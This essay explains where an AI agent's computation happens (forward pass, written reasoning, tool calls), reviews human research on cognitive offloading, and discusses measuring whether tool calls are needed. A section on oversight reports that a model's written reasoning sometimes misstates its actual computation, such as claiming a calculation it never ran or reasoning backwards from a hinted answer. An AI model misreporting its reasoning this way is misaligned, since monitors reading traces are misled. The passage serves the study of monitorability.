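# When AI agents use tools instead of computing internally, and what that does for oversight

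## Where an agent's computation can take place

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, with a large language model picking each step. The language model is a neural network that developers have trained to continue text. Around it sits ordinary software, the harness, which feeds text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. Neither part is an agent on its own. Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes the same point about testing: whoever evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. (Anthropic is the company that develops the Claude models.)

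A tool is outside software that the harness makes available to the model, such as a search engine, a database or a Python interpreter. Some tools do things that no network can do alone, like sending an email or fetching today's weather. Others do work that the model might have managed without help, so the agent can choose where to do it.

To multiply 4,827 by 9,316, an agent can produce the answer directly from the network, write out the working first, or have Python compute it. All three methods should give 44,968,332, but they leave very different material for anyone checking the answer.

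### Inside the network

Language models process text in tokens, which are chunks of a few characters each. In one run of the network, called a forward pass, the model converts the tokens into lists of numbers, transforms those numbers through a stack of layers, and outputs a score for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are not text, so people cannot read them directly.

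An eight-digit answer usually takes more than one pass, because many models write long numbers in pieces. *Rune article companion* gives the example of Llama, Meta's family of models, which splits long numbers into groups of three digits. "Answering in one pass" is therefore a slight simplification. It means answering without writing any working first.

Multiplication is awkward to do this way because of the middle digits. The thousands digit of 44,968,332, for example, depends on four products of single digits (4 × 6, 8 × 1, 2 × 3 and 7 × 9), which add up to 101, and on a carry of 7 from the columns to the right. The total is 108, so the digit is 8 and 10 carries over. The carry from the right depends on six more products. A network that answers directly has to combine all ten products in its activations.

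Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small networks on this kind of problem, four digits by four. Networks trained only on questions and answers got less than 1% right. They learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but not the middle ones, and a larger network with 12 layers did no better. A network with two layers reached 100% when the training data at first included the written steps and then dropped them a few at a time. A small network can therefore do the calculation internally, but training on questions and answers alone did not teach it how.

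These networks were purpose-built, so they are weak evidence of what a leading model can do today. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test from June 2026, three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3) got every multiplication right, from 12 × 12 up to a pair of nine-digit numbers. Their scores show that the answers were correct, but not where the computation took place.

An outside reader who receives only "44,968,332" can redo the multiplication to check the answer, but can't tell how the model reached it. Researchers with access to the model's activations can learn some of the method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. Anthropic, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), found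 that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

The researchers had seen the model use a different method from the one taught in school. Their technique for inspecting the computation captured only a fraction of it, and a person needed several hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. That is too slow for checking the arithmetic from a working day.

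### In written reasoning

A model can also write text before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. For the multiplication it might run:

```
4,827 × 9,000 = 43,443,000
4,827 ×   300 =  1,448,100
4,827 ×    16 =     77,232
Total         = 44,968,332
```

Splitting a multiplication problem into partial products is a natural layout for a model to use. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared this with other procedures, including column multiplication and rounding, and found that models favoured partial products.

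Writing helps because a written token carries a result from the model's top layer back to the bottom, where later forward passes can use it. In the standard Transformer, the design on which most language models rest, information within a single pass moves only upwards through the layers. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes the chain of thought as working memory, and argues that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to go through it at some point. The model still does all the work itself, so written reasoning and the forward pass both count as internal computation.

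The reader can now check far more. If the model had written 1,484,100 on the second line, anyone could find the error by redoing the arithmetic. But the reader can't tell from the text whether these lines produced the answer. The network might have reached the total some other way and written plausible steps to accompany it.

Anthropic's researchers found evidence that Claude's written reasoning does not always match its internal computation. When they asked for the square root of 0.64, the activations showed the intermediate step that Claude had written down. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but they found no evidence of it in the network. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to the hinted value. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete but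 still think they are worth reading, because an overseer can learn from a partial account. That seems right, as long as the overseer remembers that the account is partial.

### In a tool

With a tool the model does not do the arithmetic at all. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers. It writes a structured request, and other software acts on it. For the multiplication the sequence goes like this:

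1. The harness lists the available tools in the prompt. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out what inputs the tool accepts. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows how its interface turns these entries into text ahead of the conversation, so the model reads about its tools just as it reads the user's question.
2. The model writes a tool call, which consists of the name of a tool and the arguments for it:

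```
{"name": "python", "input": {"code": "print(4827 * 9316)"}}
```

3. The harness recognises the request, takes out the code and runs it. During this step Python is computing and the network is idle.
4. The harness adds the output, 44968332, to the conversation and sends the whole text back to the model. An identifier ties each result to its call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, which matters when a model makes several calls at once.
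5. The model continues from the longer text. It may write the final answer or request another call, in which case the cycle repeats.

The model receives the tool's description from step 1 and its result from step 4, but never its code. If the tool is faulty, nothing in the loop reveals the fault. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers instead of leaving them to the developer. A single request can then trigger several searches before the developer's program receives a response, which lists the calls and their results.

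The trace is the stored record of the messages, any reasoning that the provider exposes, the tool calls and their results. A reader can use it to rerun the line of Python and get the same number, and to compare the arguments with the question. If the model had swapped two digits and written 4872 * 9316, Python would have returned 45,387,552, the correct product of the wrong numbers, and the reader could have seen the mistake in the call.

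The tool call still does not show why the model used the tool, or whether its final answer depended on the result. A trace can also differ from what actually happened. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight, though the flight is booked only if the reservation is in the airline's database.

### The decision to call is a prediction

In the loop above, the network scores every possible next token, as it always does, and the software picks one. If that token opens a tool call, a call begins, and if it is an ordinary word, the model has started to answer in text. No separate component considers the problem and decides whether to use a tool.

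*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, decides whether to call a tool. With written reasoning switched off, the first token of the response determines the choice. The study used 500 pairs of coding prompts, each several hundred tokens long, that differed only in one verb. The model began a tool call when asked to "write" a function but answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb changed the model's choice, so the pairs cannot show how often wording matters in ordinary use. On separate tasks, though, the average probability of a tool call fell from about 0.85 with neutral wording to 0.004 with verbs like "discuss".

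A request to discuss a function is a different task, so text is a sensible reply. The effect of the other manipulation is harder to explain this way. When Gong and colleagues removed the template for formatting calls, calls almost disappeared, although the tasks were as hard as before. So the prediction depends on the text supplied by the harness as well as on the problem. In models that reason in writing first, it also depends on that reasoning.

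Developers can also decide for the model whether it calls a tool. Anthropic lets them forbid tool calls and, on some models, force one. When a call is forced, the interface supplies the start of the response and the model generates the rest.

### Why researchers speak of offloading

People have the same three options for a hard sum: do it in their head, work it out on paper, or use a calculator. Psychologists call getting this kind of help cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, so that it takes less mental effort. Their examples are tilting the head to look at a rotated picture and setting a reminder on a phone. In an interview with the Psychonomic Society, *For a cognitive boost, offload it*, Gilbert also counts physical aids, such as a written shopping list.

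The term "offloading" suits models because the human research is largely about how people choose whether to offload. People base that choice partly on how they rate their own abilities, and those ratings can be wrong, according to the review's key points, reprinted by Neuroscience News in *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*. A model that calls a calculator for 12 + 7, or skips it for a product it cannot compute, seems to make the same mistake. For this reason, *SMART* (2025), a method for reducing needless tool calls, is modeled on human decision-making.

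*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) draws on the psychologist Donald Norman's work on cognitive artifacts. In Norman's account, a shopping list replaces recall with the easier task of recognition, without changing the shopper's memory. The paper describes agents' memory stores and tool interfaces similarly, as "persistent, inspectable, and reusable external structures" that take over burdens from the model.

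The analogy between human offloading and a model's tool use has limits. A model performs no physical action when it calls a tool. A person who writes partial products on paper is offloading, but a model that writes them in its chain of thought hasn't passed any work to another system. Researchers can also ask people how confident they feel, but evidence is needed to show whether a language model has anything like a judgement of its own ability and whether its tool calls follow from one.

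### Calibration and oversight

Two questions follow, which different groups of researchers have mostly studied separately. One is whether the choice is well calibrated, meaning that the model calls a tool when, and only when, the expected gain is worth the money and time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for needing a tool. The numbers may be too large to handle, the model may not know a fact, or a procedure may have too many steps to follow without error. The paper classes 235 × 48 as easy, arithmetic with trillions as hard, and 4,827 × 9,316 as in between, because one model needs Python for it and another does not.

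In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured separately when each of four small open models needed a tool. On arithmetic, between 26.5% and 54.0% of the models' decisions were wrong by this measure, because they either called a tool unnecessarily or failed to call one when they needed it.

The other question is whether moving work into tools helps the people who oversee the agent. They rely on monitors, which are people or models that read a trace to detect errors or misconduct. Reading the trace matters because a benchmark score can conceal dangerous actions the agent took to reach it, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues warn in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A tool call gives a monitor more reliable evidence than a chain of thought, because other software ran the code and returned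 the output. But a model could also work out 44,968,332 in its activations, call Python anyway and ignore the result, and the trace would look the same.

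## How people choose between their own minds and external aids

Psychologists studied how people choose between mental arithmetic and a calculator long before language models could call tools. Their experiments offer a way to measure whether someone chose well, and they show that people can choose badly even when they know their own abilities.

### Comparing forced and free choices

Watching people choose freely when to use an aid is not enough to measure how much it helps them. Suppose a student solves 50 easy multiplications mentally and gets 96% right, then solves 50 hard ones with a calculator and gets 98% right. If the student would have got only 30% of the hard problems right without the calculator, it raised accuracy on those problems by 68 percentage points. The two observed scores differ by only two points because the student used the calculator on harder problems.

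Siegler and Lemaire (1997), in *Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication*, avoided this distortion with what they called the choice/no-choice method. People must do some problems without the aid and others with it, and they choose freely on the rest. The two forced conditions give an unbiased estimate of how well each method works for each person. Their free choices show whether they pick the method that works better for them.

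In *The Strategic Nature of Changing Your Mind*, Walsh and Anderson (2009) tracked the mouse cursor while people chose between solving multiplications mentally and using an on-screen calculator. People quickly started moving towards one option but sometimes switched to the other, which suggests a fast first judgement followed by a more considered one.

### The optimal-reminders task

A calculator may be more accurate than mental arithmetic but slower, so the better choice depends on how much a person values speed. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Use of Reminders*, removed this ambiguity with a memory task in which people earn points for each item they remember, but fewer points per item if they use reminders.

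Engeler and Gilbert (2020) describe one version of the task in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*. Participants drag numbered circles on a screen to the bottom of a box in order. Ten of the 25 circles in each round first appear in a colour that matches another side of the box, then fade to yellow after two seconds. When participants reach one of these circles, they have to drag it to the side that matches its original colour.

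A participant can keep these instructions in mind, or can drag each special circle close to its side as soon as it appears, so that its position serves as a reminder. A correct circle earns 10 points without reminders and between 1 and 9 points with them, depending on the round.

The best choice follows from the person's accuracy in the forced rounds. Let *u* be the share of circles the person gets right unaided, *a* the share with reminders, and *v* the points on offer with reminders. The average earnings per circle are 10 × *u* unaided and *v* × *a* with reminders. The two are equal when:

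```
v = 10 × u / a
```

For someone who remembers 55% of circles unaided and 95% with reminders, the break-even offer is 10 × 0.55 / 0.95, or about 5.8 points. At 6 points, this person would average 5.7 points per circle with reminders and 5.5 from memory, so reminders are slightly better. At 5 points, they would average only 4.75 with reminders, about 14% less than from memory.

The break-even offer is calculated for each person, so using reminders often is not in itself a mistake. Someone with a poor memory has a lower break-even offer and should accept reminders more often.

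### How far people depart from the best choice

People usually choose reminders more often than is optimal. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues found a significant bias of this kind in three experiments, even when participants had a financial incentive to choose well. The bias was fairly stable in each person over time and tended to be larger in people who underrated their own memory.

Underrating one's memory is an error of metacognition, the ability to judge and regulate one's own thinking. Engeler and Gilbert tested whether correcting this error would also correct people's choices. They randomly assigned 116 people to a feedback group or a control group. The feedback group predicted their score before each forced round and learned afterwards how far off they had been. The control group did the same rounds without predictions or feedback. Both groups then chose freely at each of the nine offers.

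The researchers estimated the offer at which each person was equally likely to pick either method. They subtracted that offer from the person's break-even offer to get the bias, so a positive bias means the person chose reminders too often.

| Group average, from Engeler and Gilbert | Control | Feedback |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy unaided | 50.2% | 56.2% |
| Accuracy with reminders | 96.3% | 95.9% |
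| Predicted minus actual unaided accuracy | −14.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Bias towards reminders, in points on offer | 1.16 | 1.64 |

The feedback changed people's judgements of their memory but not their choices. The control group expected to remember about 36% unaided and 90% with reminders. A rough calculation from these averages puts their break-even offer at 3.9 points, and they switched to reminders at about 4.1, so their choices were almost perfect given what they believed. The same calculation puts the feedback group's break-even offer at about 5.9 points, yet they switched at about 4.2.

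So underconfidence could account for the whole bias in one group but almost none of it in the feedback group, where something else must have pushed people towards reminders. Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people dislike the effort of remembering, but they also mention a wish for steadier scores and a fear of looking stupid. The design allows another explanation, because all the forced rounds came before the free ones. Practice or tiredness could have changed people's accuracy in between and made the estimated bias too high or too low.

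### The case for and against confidence as the cause

People's confidence in their own memory seems to influence whether they use external aids. In a 2015 experiment described in a review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, people who expected to remember less set more reminders. Their expectations were unrelated to how well they actually remembered (a correlation of −0.01), so poor memory cannot explain the result.

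Gilbert, Bird and colleagues also changed people's confidence directly. They gave some participants easier practice rounds, and they described the same level of performance as excellent to some and as having room for improvement to others. Neither change affected how well people remembered, but those who became more confident relied less on reminders. Even so, a group that had become overconfident still used too many reminders. If confidence were the only cause, that group should have used too few.

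*Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, by Richmond, Burnett and colleagues, reports results that are harder to reconcile with the confidence account. The researchers gave 208 students the circle task and a second task that involved recalling strings of letters, which students could type out as notes. In each task, students completed one block without the aid, one in which they had to use it, and one in which they could choose. The researchers expected underconfident students to offload more often, but they found no significant relationship between underconfidence and offloading in either task, whether students had to remember one item or eight.

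Students with less working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, did not offload more often either, although they generally gained more from it. Some of them probably used the aids too little.

This result weakens the confidence account without refuting it. The students made their predictions before the main blocks but chose freely only at the end, after learning a good deal about their own performance. Richmond and colleagues think their measure may have been too coarse, and they excluded 155 of the 363 participants. They also compared confidence with how often students offloaded, whereas the break-even studies measured how far each person departed from their own best choice.

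*Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting, only partially attributable to overconfidence* reports that more compulsive people set fewer reminders, and that overconfidence explained only part of the difference.

Advice may be a more reliable remedy than self-knowledge. The bias disappeared when Gilbert, Bird and colleagues told people which method was likely to score more points. In *Overreliance on inefficient computer-mediated information retrieval is countermanded by strategy advice*, Weis and Kunde (2023) gave people puzzles such as "A + 5 = F", where they had to judge whether counting five letters on from A gives F. People relied too much on an inefficient computer aid, and simple advice about when to use each method countered this. With advice, people don't have to judge their own ability or calculate from it which method is better, so these results do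 not show which step had gone wrong.

### Effort, value and habit

Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020) tested whether people set too many reminders partly to avoid the effort of remembering. They paid participants for points, which should make that effort more worthwhile. If people were only misjudging their memory, payment should change nothing, since they would already believe they were choosing the best method. According to the review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, payment significantly reduced the bias toward reminders but did not eliminate it.

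That supports effort avoidance, though payment could also have made people compare the two methods more carefully. It also affects how to interpret the feedback group's behaviour, because Engeler and Gilbert paid everyone a fixed $7.50, so extra points were worth nothing outside the game. By switching at about 4.2 points, the feedback group gave up roughly 1.6 points per circle to avoid relying on memory. That may be a sensible choice for someone who finds remembering tiresome, so whether it counts as a mistake depends on whether the researcher considers the effort of remembering as well as the points.

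Gilbert includes more of them in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024), a simple computational model of the choice. An item held in memory takes up limited capacity that the person could have used for something else. A reminder takes a small physical action, but there is almost no limit to how many a person can set. The person weighs both costs against the value of remembering. In simplified form, a reminder is worth setting when:

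```
(a − u) × value of remembering  >  cost of the reminder − cost of using memory
```

If a reminder raises the chance of remembering an item from 55% to 95%, the expected gain is 0.4 times the item's value. That may not justify the effort of setting a reminder for a trivial item, but it probably does for an important one. People should therefore offload what matters most to them, and Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert, in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, found that they do.

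There is also evidence for Gilbert's proposal that keeping something in memory makes it harder to remember other things. In experiments by Storm and Stone (2015), described by Richmond and colleagues, people studied a list of words and then either saved it to a file or did not. Those who saved it recalled more words from a second list. This benefit depended on saving being reliable, presumably because people who distrust a file keep trying to remember its contents.

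Some choices depend more on habit than on how much effort each method takes. Scarampi and Gilbert made people use either reminders or memory in the first part of an experiment and let them choose in the second. Participants tended to stay with the method they had just used, according to Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues.

### Knowing and acting on it

People can offload badly because they misjudge their own ability, or because they judge it correctly but don't act on that judgment. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues illustrate the difference with studies of children and older adults.

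In one study, adults aged 65 to 84 did worse than younger adults at remembering unaided. They were also overconfident about their memory and, consistent with that, did not set enough reminders to make up the difference.

Redshaw and colleagues gave a similar task to children aged about 7 to 13, who had to remember either one item or three and predict how well they would do. Children under nine understood that three items were harder, if anything more clearly than the older children did, but they were just as likely to set reminders for one item as for three. Children of 11 and over set many more reminders for three items, as adults do.

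Instruction can help. In a different memory task, even four-year-olds who had been shown how to set reminders set more of them when there was more to remember. When children had to invent the method themselves, only older ones did this.

Boldt and Gilbert used brain imaging to look for the same distinction in adults. They trained a computer program to tell from brain activity whether a person wanted a reminder. The program could also distinguish high confidence from low without being trained to, but less reliably than a program trained on confidence directly. Judging one's memory and deciding to get help therefore seem to involve overlapping but separate processes.

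### What people lose by offloading

Relying on an aid can leave a person knowing less afterwards. Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) ran three experiments with 172 people each, which Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) summarise in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Offloading improved performance on the task but worsened it on a later, unexpected memory test. The harm almost vanished when people had to offload but knew that a test was coming. People can therefore offload and still learn, but they tend not to learn the material when they expect to have the aid.

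People who store information externally may also fail to notice when it changes. Risko and colleagues (2019), in *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, had people save lists of words and then secretly added a word to a saved list. People rarely noticed. Someone who has not memorised a list has little to check the saved copy against, so they have to trust it.

Oertel and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in programming. Their 35 participants wrote one short program themselves and another with a chatbot's help. The researchers then planted errors in both programs and asked the participants to find them. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Those who had relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. Unlike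 the people with the altered lists, all the participants in this study knew there were errors to find, so they had a better chance of noticing them.

People can forget the material they offload without losing their ability to remember. Scarampi and Gilbert found no effect of earlier reminder use on later unaided memory, at least in the short term. Refusing an aid has a drawback too, since people in the 2020 experiments forgot about 45% of items without reminders and only about 5% with them.

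### Judging whether AI saves time

People have had decades to learn what a calculator or a calendar can do for them, but much less time to learn this about AI systems, whose abilities vary more from task to task. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can predict how much time a chatbot will save on short tasks, such as naming Olympic medallists or summarising an article.

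Some of the study's 1,237 participants predicted how long each of 24 tasks would take, alone and with AI. Others did the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. People's predictions for working alone were off by less than three seconds on average. With AI, the tasks took almost a minute longer than people had predicted.

The chatbot saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones. It made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake saving effort for saving time. On one logic problem, people expected AI to save more than two minutes, but it added nearly two minutes.

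GPT-4o took only about three seconds to respond, and users spent most of their time writing prompts and reading answers, so a faster model would not have helped much. More capable models might produce answers that need less reading, and they can save time on longer work. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants finished their programs significantly faster with the chatbot.

Yu and colleagues decided whether the people doing the tasks would use AI, so their study had the two forced conditions of the choice/no-choice method but not the free-choice one. The results show that people misjudge the benefit of AI, but not how often this leads them to use it when they should not.

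*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people practised fractions with an AI assistant, then took a test without it. The assistant gave hints by default and full answers only if people chose to ask for them. During practice, some participants saw messages about how much help they had been requesting and what this meant for their skills. The messages cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by about half.

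Other participants could earn 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help, 5 if they used an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. The researchers found no evidence that these points had any effect.

This is nearly the reverse of the reminder experiments, where payment reduced offloading and feedback did not. But the feedback was different. Engeler and Gilbert told people how accurate their predictions had been, whereas Maier and colleagues told people how using the assistant was affecting them and asked them to reflect on it, which is closer to advice.

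### What carries over to language models

The choice/no-choice method suits models even better than people. Researchers can use a harness to withhold a tool, require it or leave the choice open, and give the model the same problem each time. People remember problems they have solved, which is why Yu and colleagues compared different groups. Researchers can start a model afresh for every attempt, so the order of the conditions need not affect the results.

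The break-even rule also applies to AI models, with money and delay in place of points. Each model has its own break-even point for a tool, just as each person has their own break-even offer for reminders.

A model that calls a calculator for 12 + 7 may be misjudging its ability or failing to act on a correct judgment. In the first case, it contains no usable signal that it could manage alone. The overconfident older adults made the opposite error and underestimated their need for reminders. In the second case, the model contains such a signal but calls the tool anyway, as the younger children set reminders regardless of difficulty. Better self-assessment might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second.

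Other parts of the human research apply less well to AI models. People avoid remembering partly because it feels like work, and researchers have not established that models have a similar feeling. Models also do not get tired between the first problem and the fiftieth. If a model calls tools too often, the cause has to be something else, such as its training or instructions.

A model does not lose a skill by using a calculator during a task. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers set during training, which normally stay fixed while it works. It can multiply just as well after sending every multiplication to Python, whereas a student who hands every fraction to an assistant may be worse at fractions by the end of the afternoon.

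## How to tell whether a tool call was needed

When an agent uses a calculator, the trace shows the call and the answer, but not what the model would have answered alone. Nor does the trace show what the calculator would have added when the agent skips it. *ToolGate* (2026), which describes a way to filter the tool calls of agents that work with images, notes that this problem arises in valuing any call, because a single run can include the call or skip it, but not both. Researchers can get the missing result by running the task again with the tool withheld or required, as in the choice/no-choice method. Otherwise someone has to judge in advance which tasks need a tool.

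### Labels fixed by the question

It is simpler to decide in advance which requests need a tool. In *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023) collected requests that models cannot satisfy alone and others, such as common-sense questions, that they can. People checked both groups by hand. The researchers then asked each model whether it needed a tool and compared its yes-or-no answer with the label. *ToolFailBench* (2026) also labels its tasks in advance, 750 that require a tool and 250 that do not, but it records whether the model makes a call.

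A language model can do the labelling too. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, labels a call necessary only if "a competent model" could not answer correctly without the tool. Trivial arithmetic and double-checking do not count.

Fixed labels are easy to produce, and they let researchers grade every model against the same answers. They work well for questions that nearly all models, or almost none, can answer without a tool. But 4,827 × 9,316 has no correct fixed label, because some models need Python for it and others do not. A judge who has to imagine "a competent model" is labelling the question for a different model from the one being tested. The labels also go out of date as models improve.

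### Labels that depend on the model

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define necessity separately for each model. A tool is necessary when the model cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. Nobody can directly observe where a model's ability to do this ends, so researchers have to estimate it from the model's performance.

Cheng and colleagues estimate it like this:

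1. They give the model each question ten times without a tool, at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness the software uses in picking each token, so the ten answers can differ.
2. If all ten answers are right, the tool counts as unnecessary for that model. If any answer is wrong, it counts as necessary.
3. They then offer the tool and record whether the model calls it.

On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, the calculator was labeled necessary for 14.4% with Qwen3-8B and 52.1% with Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller model. The two models' labels therefore differ on at least 37.7% of the problems, and using one label for both models on any of those problems would be wrong for one of them.

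Sun and colleagues use a version that takes less compute, in which the model must answer each task once without the tool. If the answer is right, they count the tool as unnecessary. A single answer is a noisier measure, since a model can guess correctly or fail at something it usually gets right.

### How strict the label is

Requiring ten right answers out of ten sets a high bar. If a model has a chance *p* of answering correctly on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *N* runs is:

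```
1 − p^N
```

A model that solves a task 95% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.95^10). Repeating the experiment could therefore easily reverse the task's label by chance. The table gives the chance that a task is labeled tool-necessary for different numbers of runs.

| Accuracy without the tool | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 15 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
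| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 79% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

In Cheng and colleagues' data, going from five runs to fifteen raised the average share of tool-necessary problems from 26.2% to 34.7% in arithmetic, and from 22.5% to 31.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.9 had a smaller effect, increasing the arithmetic share from 29.9% to 33.3%.

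The researchers defend the strict standard by arguing that a model in real use has to be reliable, and that one that is only sometimes right may still benefit from help. That is reasonable where a single wrong answer would have serious consequences. However, they recorded the models' tool calls with randomness switched off, so that the software always took the highest-scoring token, while the ten earlier runs included random choices. One unlucky choice in those runs could make a task count as tool-necessary even if the model would have answered it correctly with randomness off.

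### Necessity, utility and affordability

A model may need help that the tool would not provide. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares results on each task without the tool, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model.

A tool call is necessary if the model can't reach an acceptable score without the tool. Its utility is the score with the tool minus the score without it, which can be negative. The call is affordable if that gain is worth its cost. If the budget allows only *K* calls, it's best to use them on the *K* tasks with the largest positive gains.

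The need for a tool limits how much it can help. A model that scores 0.9 out of 1 alone can gain at most 0.1 from any tool. But a tool may help little even when the need is large. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe 500 names that had come up in real ChatGPT conversations. One was "CDA01", a component for metering electricity, according to a web search. Without search, the model fell short on 350 of the names, and search improved its score on only 44% of these. On the 150 names it already described well, search made 32% of the descriptions worse.

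Necessity is easier to estimate than utility because it depends only on the model and the task. To estimate utility, an agent also has to predict what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

Wu and colleagues also compare true need and utility with what the model appears to perceive. To measure perceived need, they ask the model questions such as whether it knows the answer, without describing any particular tool. To measure perceived utility, they assume that a model that calls the tool expects a benefit. That is a strong assumption. Calls almost disappeared when Gong and colleagues removed the template for formatting them, and this seems unlikely to have changed the model's estimate of the tool's benefit.

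Asking a model whether it needs a tool is a flawed test because the question can change whether it calls one. Cheng and colleagues had models say whether a tool was necessary before starting the task. When asked first, Qwen3-8B made a different choice about whether to call a tool on 49% of the arithmetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B said it needed no tool for any TruthfulQA question, although it was unreliable on over a quarter of them without one.

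### When a call is worth its cost

A call is worth making when:

```
(accuracy with the tool − accuracy without it) × value of a right answer  >  extra cost of the call
```

This is the rule for setting reminders, applied to tools. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and the tool raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97. The expected gain is 0.07, so the call is worth making if the penalty for making it is 0.05, but not if it is 0.10. If a right answer is worth 10, the expected gain is 0.70 and the call is worth making with either penalty.

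The extra cost is the fees, delay and additional text the model has to process when it uses the tool, minus what it would have used working alone. It can be negative, because a short line of Python may take less time and text than a page of written reasoning. The value in the formula covers only the benefit of being right and leaves out any benefit from giving other people something they can check.

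The same formula gives the accuracy below which a model should call a tool. If the tool's accuracy is 0.97 and each call carries a penalty of 0.05, that threshold is 0.92. With a penalty of 0.10, it drops to 0.87. Wang and colleagues also propose that an agent should rely on itself above some level of confidence, but they let that level vary with the agent's tolerance for risk and the circumstances of its use.

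Wang and colleagues would have agents call tools only when necessary, which is stricter than the decision rule. Under that rule, if the penalty for a call is 0.01, even a model that is right 95% of the time should make the call. They argue that a model will not get better at tasks it could do itself if it keeps delegating them. This is a reason to limit tool calls during training, but a weak one for a model whose weights no longer change.

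The rule can also conflict with the ten-run label. For the model that is right 95% of the time, a call with a penalty of 0.05 gains only 0.02, so it is not worth making. Yet the task has a 40% chance of being labeled tool-necessary, in which case the model is marked down for skipping the call.

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) extends the rule to tasks that take several tools: the agent should add another tool as long as the gain in expected value at least covers its cost. But the agent has to value calls together when the answer depends on all of them. For example, finding tonight's price for a Tokyo hotel in euros takes both the price in yen and the current exchange rate. Looking up the price alone does not produce a right answer, so an agent that values one call at a time would never start.

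Researchers who apply the rule also have to distinguish average accuracy from the result of a single run. If a model gets a question right half the time, with or without the tool, the tool doesn't help. But someone who runs the model once each way and picks the better result will have a right answer 75% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their best possible policy, which relies on this kind of hindsight, is an upper bound and that no agent could follow it in advance. The problem is probably worse for GPT-5.5, which they ran at a temperature of 1, than for their open models, which they ran at 0.

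### Scoring the decisions

Once each task has a label, every decision has one of four outcomes:

| | Model called the tool | Model did not call it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed | Correct call | Underuse |
| Tool not needed | Overuse | Correct restraint |

The mismatch rate is the share of all tasks that end in overuse or underuse. It is easy to compute, but it gives both errors equal weight, even though an unneeded call to a free calculator wastes only a moment and a skipped call may lead to a wrong answer.

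The mismatch rate also depends on the mix of tasks. A model that always called a tool would have a rate of 25% on *ToolFailBench*, where a quarter of the tasks don't require one, and 75% if the proportions were reversed. *ToolFailBench* avoids this problem by separately reporting how often a model skips the tool on tasks that require one and how often it calls a tool on tasks that don't.

The total number of calls is even less informative. Suppose 50 out of 100 tasks need a tool. One model calls it on exactly those 50, and another calls it on the other 50. Both make 50 calls, but their mismatch rates are 0% and 100%, respectively. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another model from Alibaba, had a milder version of this problem when Wu and colleagues had it describe their 500 names. It searched for 56% of them, close to the 51% that would have been best in hindsight. But it scored 0.80, while the best choice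 of searches would have scored 0.88, so it made about the right number of searches but often for the wrong names.

For the same reason, a method that reduces the number of calls has not necessarily made a model better calibrated. Sun and colleagues use a measure that takes account of what the model loses:

```
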